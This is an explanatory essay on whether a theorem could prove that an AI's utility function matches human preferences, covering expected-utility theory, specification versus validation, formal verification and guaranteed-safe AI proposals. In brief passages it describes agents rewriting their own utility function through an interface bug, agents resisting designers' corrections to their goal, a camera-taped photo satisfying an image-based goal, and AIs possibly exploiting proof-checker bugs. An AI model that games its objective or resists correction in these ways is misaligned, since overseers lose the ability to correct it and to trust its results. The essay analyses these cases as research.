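# Proving that a utility function captures human preferences

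## Utility functions, specifications and proofs

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use them to state goals. An AI with a given utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility. Since a utility function is a mathematical object, people can prove theorems about it. Some researchers have asked whether a theorem could show that an AI's utility function matches what people want.

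Suppose a utility function gives 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that you have coffee, so an AI that maximizes it will pick whichever action makes coffee most likely. The AI will also accept any side effect to raise that probability from 0.990 to 0.991, because a world with coffee and a burnt kitchen scores the same as a world with coffee and an intact one. Each of these results can be proved in one line, but the proofs don't establish what "you" or "coffee" refers to, and they would still hold if "coffee" meant tea.

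The example comes from *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a question posted on the web forum LessWrong, which considers several ways of writing the function down. One could describe coffee physically, as a property of an arrangement of atoms, but the post finds no way to begin and compares the attempt to defining a cat by a formula over pixels. One could ask for coffee in English, but the AI would then need an earlier goal of turning English sentences into formal functions and maximizing them, which looks harder to formalize than coffee. Rewarding the AI whenever it brings coffee avoids the problem, but it gives up on choosing the function in advance. Pointing to a person who slavishly maximizes coffee doesn't help either, because that person relies on an intuitive sense of what having coffee means.

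This difficulty doesn't arise in games, because winning at chess or Go is a property of a formal system, and a programmer can write it down exactly. For coffee, "1 if an image classifier outputs *coffee*" is also an exact utility function, since the classifier is a function from pixels to numbers. But it is defined over images rather than the world, so a photograph of a cup of coffee taped over the camera would score 1. One respondent to the LessWrong question placed most of the difficulty of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) in specifying things in the world, and pointed to the problem of ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world, and the problem is to find whatever in an AI's ontology corresponds to the things people care about.

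### Preferences as numbers

The usual justification for utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from a finite set of outcomes. A lottery p assigns each outcome x a probability p(x); no probability is negative, and together they add up to 1. A preference ordering ranks the lotteries, and the theorem places four conditions on it:

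- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if p ranks at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, then p ranks at least as high as r.
- Continuity: if q lies strictly between p and r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then a gamble between p and some third lottery r is better than a gamble between q and r at the same odds.

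If an ordering meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's. The expected utility of p is the probability-weighted average Σ p(x)u(x).

The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For each outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which the outcomes are holidays in Paris, in Rome and in a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of Paris and a 30 percent chance of the village, then Rome gets 0.7.

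The choice of 1 and 0 as end points was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes each lottery's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the ranking of the lotteries stays the same. The utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 therefore express the same preferences as 5, 3.8 and 1, and a coffee function with values 100 and 37 expresses the same preferences as one with values 1 and 0. The theorem also includes the converse, that two functions representing the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by such a scaling and shift.

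Adding a constant to a utility function preserves preferences only if the constant is added to every outcome. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3, chocolate 8 and no ice cream 0, so a 50% chance of chocolate (worth 4) beats vanilla for certain. If 4 is added only to the two flavours, the preference appears to flip, because the gamble is worth half of 12, or 6, and vanilla is worth 7. Adding 4 to "no ice cream" as well makes the gamble worth 8 and restores the original preference.

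The target of a proof of a match is therefore a whole family of functions. The numbers alone also give no exchange rate between two people, because stretching either person's scale doesn't change that person's preferences. In the LessWrong article *utility function*, an agent pursues chocolate ice cream, and utility measures how strongly it does so relative to other things and is not a further good that it pursues.

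The theorem supplies a utility function only for people whose preferences meet all four conditions, and some people's do not. Li concedes that completeness is an idealization, since people sometimes find options hard to compare, and that there is experimental evidence against independence. The most famous example is the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices violate independence.

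### Formal languages and their models

Li wrote the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker, and the result illustrates what "formal" means. A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and a grammar exact enough for a machine to tell which strings are sentences. Axioms are sentences accepted without proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. According to Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), most systems of this kind use first-order logic to encode set theory, category theory or type theory, and then add a vocabulary suited to their field.

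The word "model" can mean a description of some part of the world, as in science and engineering, or, as in logic, any structure in which a given set of axioms is true. A traveller's ranking of holidays and a decorator's ranking of paints are both models of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in the logical sense. A theorem holds in every model of its axioms, so theorems about the coffee function are not specific to coffee. In Li's Lean definitions, the outcomes belong to an arbitrary finite type X, and replacing a label such as "Paris" throughout would not affect any proof.

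Looking for models of a set of axioms can also show which agents satisfy them. Li's continuity condition, as printed, is slightly stronger than the one above. It requires only that p rank at least as high as q, so it also covers the case where q is p. In that case, some mixture of p with a worse lottery must be better than p, which independence rules out. The only agents that satisfy both conditions are therefore indifferent among all lotteries, so the machine-checked theorem is correct but applies only to them. Requiring q to lie strictly between p and r fixes the problem.

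A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system should do or aim at. Formal verification means proving, usually with a machine-checked proof, that the system satisfies its specification. Validation means judging whether the specification expresses what its writers meant, which a proof checker does not do. An AI's utility function is a specification in this sense. Programmers might prove that an AI satisfies the coffee function, but they would still have to check whether the function is about coffee.

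### Description length and the universal prior

Expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities, and the theory does not specify where the probabilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, while Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey treated them as an individual's degrees of belief. An AI that reasons about the whole world also needs a prior, which is the probability distribution it starts with before it has any evidence. Several attempts to define a goal formally rely on the universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It descends from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s.

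The Python program `print("01"*32)` prints a string of 32 repetitions of "01" and is 14 characters long. A program that quotes all 64 digits is 73 characters long. At eight bits per character, the lengths are 112 and 584 bits. If each program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the short program outweighs the long one by a factor of 2⁴⁷², or about 10¹⁴². (Each program also needs an end marker, so that no program is the opening of another and the weights of all programs add up to no more than 1.) The string's prior probability is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it, and the shortest ones contribute most of the total. The length of the shortest is the string's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity.

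Learning from observations means discarding every program whose output conflicts with them and rescaling the weights of the rest. If the true process is computable, the initial pool includes a program for it with a weight above zero.

Three features of this prior matter to anyone building a goal on it. First, it is uncomputable, because finding all the programs that print a given string requires knowing which programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Second, it gives no weight to worlds that no program can simulate. Third, it depends on the programming language. A random-looking string is simple in a language that has a one-letter command for it. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter of fixed length, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. In prediction,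 enough data will outweigh it. But a definition that uses the prior includes a choice of language, so a theorem about the definition is also about that choice.

An early argument against simple goals also relied on description length. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) responded to people who believed they had found the one short utility function that a superintelligence needs. Yudkowsky argued that human values are many, that people do not derive a parent's love for a child from some more basic value, and that one should no more expect to compress morality into a simple function than a large computer file into ten bits. This argument works against short lists of values, but it is less effective against a short definition that points to where the values are, such as human brains, and takes the complexity from there.

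### Pursuing a goal, keeping it, and having the right one

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a powerful AI whose effects would be good for humanity. People have used "a proof of friendliness" to mean quite different theorems about such a system.

Some of these theorems concern pursuit. They show that an AI maximizes the utility function its designers gave it. The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a program with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its utility function. It rewrites any part of itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to that function. The function is taken as an axiom, and the design includes no check on it. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) calls it an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", which would include the coffee function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function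 in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) observes that any behavior is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent does, so pursuit is a substantial property only when someone has fixed the function beforehand.

Other theorems address whether an AI that can rewrite its own goal would do so. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface, through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time does best by making the switch, after which it can play any moves. An agent that scores events by its present function but fails to foresee that its modified self would act differently is indifferent to modification and may damage itself by accident. An agent that uses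 its present function and correctly predicts its modified self will see that the switch leads to lost games. Everitt and colleagues proved that every later policy this third agent adopts remains optimal by the original function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and it does not rule out tampering with the chess program that supplies the agent's scores.

Versions of the problem based on formal logic have proved harder. An agent that acts only on what it can prove is limited by Löb's theorem, which roughly implies that a consistent formal system cannot certify its own proofs as trustworthy in general, so the agent has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid this obstacle by studying agents that weigh probabilities. They prove that an agent that chooses its entire policy in a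 single step never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. They call this result "not very satisfying" because an agent that chooses only once has no later self to trust.

None of this work addresses whether the goal was a good one. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function, "tacitly assuming" that it captures what people want, and they add that protection against self-modification is little consolation if it does not. Such protection may even make things worse, because an agent that reliably keeps its goal will resist designers who try to correct an error in it. A proof that a utility function captures human preferences would have to show that the goal itself is correct, and would need premises about human beings that theorems about pursuing and preserving a goal do not include.

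### Friendly AI and after

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already separated these questions. It lists three tasks: keeping a goal constant in an AI that modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a goal framework that does not wipe out humanity by accident. To illustrate the third, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The paper describes keeping the goal constant as relatively straightforward in theory. That judgement now looks too optimistic, since nine years later Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were writing about the obstacle from Löb's theorem. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a separate name for goal preservation, and Goertzel's *Chinese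 Parent Theorem* (2010) accordingly discusses "provably steadfast" systems without considering the content of their goals.

Outsiders nevertheless came to believe that the institute was promising a "provably friendly AI", a phrase that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) rejected. The article quotes Yudkowsky's 2005 explanation of what proof was supposed to add: if the formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, so an AI could rewrite itself many times without a new risk of error each time. This argument is about keeping the AI's goal intact through those rewrites. On whether the goal is the right one, MIRI wrote that nobody could be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness covers everything people care about, and that friendliness is much harder to specify than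 security or safety because so much of it is philosophy.

Most alignment research has since turned to training AI systems on human judgements, and it is often vague about its target. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use "preferences" instead. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) still lists utility functions among the ways to put values into a form that an AI can process. Proof also still has supporters. The British government's research agency ARIA adopted "Mathematics for Safe AI" as one of its original fields of interest, based on a paper in which Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. ARIA moved this field into a broader programme, Trust Everything, Everywhere, in August 2026.

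With training, the question of whether a system has good aims comes up again for each new model. The older idea remains attractive because its answer would not depend on the model. If an ideal maximizer of a given formal function would produce good outcomes, that stays true whichever AI does the maximizing, and greater capability brings the outcome closer to the ideal. Proposals from the 2020s such as QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which defines a goal by what a person would have answered to a different question, aim at a function of this kind.

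Someone still has to build an AI that pursues the function, and a weak maximizer may do harm while working toward an outcome that a perfect one would get right. The function itself may also be wrong, however well the AI is built. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence could take in every human value except people's wish to run their own lives, and produce a future worse than death.

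## What a formal proof shows about a specification

A programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The natural specification is that the output is in order, meaning that no number comes directly before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no numbers that could be out of order.

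The verification is sound, but the validation is mistaken because "the output is in order" covers only part of what the programmer meant by sorting.

The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Weaker conditions allow other incorrect programs. If the output only has to be as long as the input, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 0, 0, 0. If it only has to contain the same values, a program can return 1, 3 and drop one of the 3s. With the full condition, the only ordered output allowed is 1, 3, 3.

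A proof can partly settle whether the list of conditions is now complete. Every finite list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so all programs that meet the specification return the same output for a given input. Any further condition on the output would either follow from the first two or rule out the only output they allow. But that output may still be wrong, since the programmer may have wanted the largest number first.

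The sorting specification also covers only the output. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one meets the specification, though with 20 numbers it may have to try 2.4 quintillion of them. So does a program that sorts correctly but also sends a copy of the list to a stranger. If the specification covers only the lists that a program returns, a program that never finishes meets it too. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, the output is no longer unique, because two customers called Jones can go in either order.

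Programmers look for missing conditions by trying a specification on examples or by proving consequences they expect it to have. Some write two versions independently and compare them. These methods can reveal a missing condition, but they can't show that nothing is missing, because the specification has to match what somebody has in mind. Writing that down in a formal language would produce a second specification with the same problem. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began a critique of program verification with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked people offering a precise definition of a vague intuitive idea how they intended "to show that they are the same".

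### Programs, models and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives the example of a factoring specification that asks for numbers A and B whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14, when the programmer expected 2 and 7. If the specification rules out 1, a program can still return −1 and −14. If it also rules out −1, prime numbers have no answer, so no program can meet the specification.

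Smith also imagines ordering a refrigerator from an independent supplier. The contract could require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and a power draw of at most 200 watts. It probably wouldn't forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer could also put a running toaster inside and complain that the temperature was too high. People read contracts against a background of common sense, which a proof checker doesn't have.

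In these examples the specification fails to express an intention. Smith was more worried about a mismatch between the model and the world. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had detected reflections from the rising moon. The officials assessing the threat dismissed the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The designers' model of what the radar might detect didn't include the moon. If they had written a formal specification and proved that the program met it, the specification and the program would both have relied on that model, so the moon would still have set off the alarm even if the proof had been flawless.

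Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how formal descriptions relate to models. Smith pointed out that there was no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. He wanted computer scientists to say that their proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since the proofs show only that a program and a specification agree. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because it runs on the same kind of model.

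Smith also asked whose intention a correct program should satisfy. In his example, the public wants peace, the president thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still contribute nothing to peace. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, likewise traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

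The philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had written in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. Fetzer replied that this confuses algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove theorems about, with running programs, which cause physical events in a machine. He argued that only observation can support a claim about what those events will be. A proof can show what the machine will do if it behaves as the axioms describe, but not that it does behave that way.

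Ten computer scientists signed a letter condemning the journal for publishing the article, which they considered a caricature of their field. Other defenders compared verification to the rest of applied mathematics, arguing that an engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and that this does not make structural engineering impossible. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle uses "code" for the thing that produces signals in a device and "program" for the mathematical object, and relies on this distinction to refute a well-known claim that verification is impossible.

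Both sides can accept that the proof is conditional. Its practical value depends on how good the evidence for the condition is. For computer chips the evidence is very good, partly because the manufacturer designs the chip to fit a written description of its instructions, so if the two disagree, the chip is usually at fault. A description of human preferences is at fault wherever it disagrees with the preferences themselves, because nobody built people to fit it.

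### Provable security

Cryptographers have decades of experience with proofs whose assumptions were incomplete. In 1979 Michael Rabin published a cipher based on a large number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and takes the remainder after division by n. Decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for anyone who has the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt without the primes can use that ability to find them. The cipher is therefore as hard to break as n is to factor, and people called it "provably secure".

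In a 2013 MIRI article on mathematical proof, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, uses this cipher to explain what such a phrase leaves out. The theorem is conditional on factoring large numbers being hard, which cryptographers assume but Rabin didn't prove.

The cipher also has a weakness, which is easiest to see from the proof. Suppose n = 77 and an attacker picks the number 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The attacker then asks someone who can decrypt for a square root of 23 modulo 77. The answer could be 10, 32, 45 or 67. If it is 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. The answer 32 also gives the primes, but 10 and 67 reveal nothing, so each attempt succeeds with probability one half.

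Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, soon pointed out that an attacker gains a great advantage by tricking the key's owner into decrypting a chosen message. In the example above, the attacker sends 23, learns the answer and has an even chance of obtaining the key. The attack uses the same method as the proof, but it doesn't contradict Rabin's theorem, because the theorem's security requirement did not cover attackers who can get messages decrypted.

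Later attacks also used information that the formal requirements left out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to break an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Attackers have also recovered secrets from a computer's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation, which don't appear in a mathematical description of the cipher.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature system with a security proof. Two years later another team showed that the system was easy to break and that the four-page proof of one of its theorems contained an error.

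MIRI therefore added the risk of an error in the proof to its doubts about specifying friendliness. It summed up its position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and said that without a proof the AI definitely won't work. The examples from cryptography support the first claim, because they show that systems with proofs can fail. They don't support the second claim, that a system without a proof must fail.

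### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what its users think it means. For a proof on paper, that includes the author's reasoning and the attention of whoever checked it. De Millo and colleagues thought program verification would fail because of this dependence on human checking. In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse it, and nobody would do that for thousands of dull pages about a program.

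A proof checker is a program with a small core, or kernel, that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model can try again. With machine checking, people can safely accept a proof they haven't read from an AI that they don't trust at all, provided that they understand what it proves.

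A formal proof still requires trust in the kernel that checks it, the computer that runs the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the specification and the model of whatever the proof is about. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that when researchers discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that an AI has exploited a bug in the kernel. Rechecking a finished proof with separate tools reduces this risk, but these tools cannot check whether a definition is the one its users wanted.

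A fault in the rest of the base can corrupt results, as happened with two libraries from Cryspen, a company that makes cryptographic software with formal proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), which is sharply critical of Cryspen, describes a bug in a component that both libraries depended on. The fault was in a lower layer than the libraries, but Symbolic Software notes that this makes no difference to someone whose system has failed. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should state what they verify, against which specifications and under which assumptions. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program someone has proved.

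The part of a formal proof that people have to trust can be much smaller than the proof itself. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents from Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't expose yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. People have to trust only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but those 26,000 lines are still the length of a long book.

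### What cheap proofs have changed

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the broadest project of this kind so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many random inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests can find crashes but can't rule them out. The team turned the tests into statements about all inputs up to a fixed size.

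EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The proofs apply to single-threaded programs running on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a formal description of how Linux behaves. Because the proofs concern compiled code, users don't have to trust the compiler, but as Keles notes, they must trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux.

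According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs don't cover multithreading problems or hardware faults.

Absence of crashes is valuable, but it is a weak specification, like "the output is in order". A library that did nothing and exited would also satisfy it, unless one of the assertions happened to catch the omission. Anthropic also proved stronger statements, including that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Claude also proved that an interpreter for part of the Python language is equivalent to a formal account of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves.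 The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the real CPython. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. This kind of validation works because CPython quickly gives a repeatable result for any test program, but there is no comparable reference for human preferences.

In mathematics, validating a formal statement can be almost trivial. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can check that the final statement is Fermat's without understanding the proof, because the statement fits on one line and uses only whole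 numbers and powers. A theorem about human preferences would be harder to validate because people disagree about what it should state.

When proofs are easy to produce, most of the work is therefore in stating the theorem correctly. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI tool that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct result is 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from a false premise, so the wrong claim became provable. Li's overly strict continuity condition was a milder case of the same fault.

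Tolmach and Klaus also describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned what was essentially the specification from the paper that introduced etcd's underlying method. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. A second AI can catch some of these errors, but in a study of specifications for programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

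Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs. Writing the definitions was also the main human bottleneck, because someone had to compare each line with its informal meaning. Giving that job to an AI too would speed up the work, but the definitions would no longer be checked by the person whose intention they are supposed to express.

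### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems that nobody fully understands. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

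The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a limit on how much an AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In symbols, the verifier would have to prove that

P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | nothing is done) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. The world model supplies both probabilities, and the specification defines "harm". If the model leaves out something like the moon, or the definition leaves out something that people care about, the inequality can hold on paper while the AI does damage.

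Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). It relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a simple trusted checker would have to verify the proof before the program could run. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that does not operate unless it receives the required proofs.

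Andrew Dickson objected to these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful would require a model of how the human body responds to every molecule the machine could produce. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles soon. Supplying a proof with a physical device isn't enough either, because someone has to inspect the device to make sure it is the one the proof describes.

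Omohundro replied that the basic laws of physics are complete for ordinary purposes. The Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity covers everything in everyday experience, and each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. He added that engineers can design systems to be provably safe and don't need to verify whatever systems already exist.

The reply about physics is the weaker of the two, because knowing the laws is different from being able to calculate with them. Other participants in the debate considered how to derive the freezing point of water from the Standard Model and ran into trouble at the oxygen nucleus, which contains 16 protons and neutrons. Direct simulations of the underlying theory could handle only about two. Engineers use approximations and measurements, which work well but are the kind of model Smith was talking about.

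The reply about design is much better, because a lock or a chip can have wide safety margins, and its maker can leave out any feature that is hard to analyse. One commenter pointed out, though, that a program that only sends ordinary requests over the internet can still set off an unknown bug in someone else's database. Stating formally that the program never causes such harm would require describing all the other systems it might affect. Another commenter asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, and Omohundro answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. A requirement such as "this chip never reveals its key" is narrow enough to state without a theory of what people value, so it gives little help with stating such a theory.

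ARIA has funded the guaranteed-safe design with public money through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check those guarantees. It has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explains why he cancelled a competition to fund teams that would build specialized AI for this purpose. Each new general-purpose model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought such models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

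The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become its director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient and has started with cybersecurity.

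Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme has funded work on that problem. Part of that work is on how people who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on a specification. The stated hope is for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a sensible aim for an electricity grid, but the match with people's wishes would have to be argued for, and nobody in the programme is offering to prove it.

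### What logic promises and forbids

In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the language in which mathematicians usually state their axioms. The theorem is that any sentence true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even if a utility function does capture human preferences, the theorem does not guarantee a proof of this, because the claim could be true of actual people without being true in every model of the axioms.

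The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to sentences that are true in every model of the axioms, not just in the real world. Suppose the axioms define the coffee function and include a symbol for "people prefer x to y", but don't constrain what people prefer. Then everyone could prefer coffee in one model of the axioms and tea in another. The claim that the coffee function matches people's preferences is true in the first model and false in the second, so the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Adding an axiom that people prefer coffee would make the match provable, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as that axiom.

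The theorem is more useful in its contrapositive form: if a claim has no proof, some model of the axioms makes it false. Examining that model may reveal which assumption is missing, as the program that returns an empty list does for the sorting specification. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and in general nobody can tell beforehand whether it will end.

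Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem, from 1931, doesn't conflict with this. It shows that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Each such sentence is true in some models of the axioms and false in others.

People also cite Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, which seems to rule out proofs about software. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

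Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program sorts lists. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then sorts its input by a method known to work. The new program sorts lists if P finishes, but never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

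The impossibility applies to a method that works for every program. Programmers can still prove that a particular program sorts, and they have done so many times. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "don't know". Omohundro's plan takes this approach and would reject any program that comes without a proof. It would reject some harmless programs, but programmers could rewrite those to make them easier to verify.

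Some programs have true properties that a given set of axioms can't prove. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove that it does. Designers can usually avoid such programs.

Proving that a utility function captures human preferences first requires a formal definition of which functions count as capturing them. Whether a program sorts depends only on its inputs and outputs, but whether its utility function captures human preferences also depends on people, and Rice's theorem does not apply until someone has supplied that definition. If the definition specifies one computable function and how to calculate it, a programmer could write the program directly from the definition and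 prove that the two agree. That proof might be easy, but it would not show whether the definition was right.

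## What a theorem about human preferences would have to state

A theorem that an AI's utility function matches human preferences has to mention four things. U is the AI's utility function. M is a model of the world, which supplies the outcomes that U scores. H is the set of people in M. Pref is a rule that takes those people and returns a preference ordering, written Pref(H). The theorem is that, for any two lotteries p and q over the outcomes in M,

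U gives p at least as high an expected value as q exactly when Pref(H) ranks p at least as high as q.

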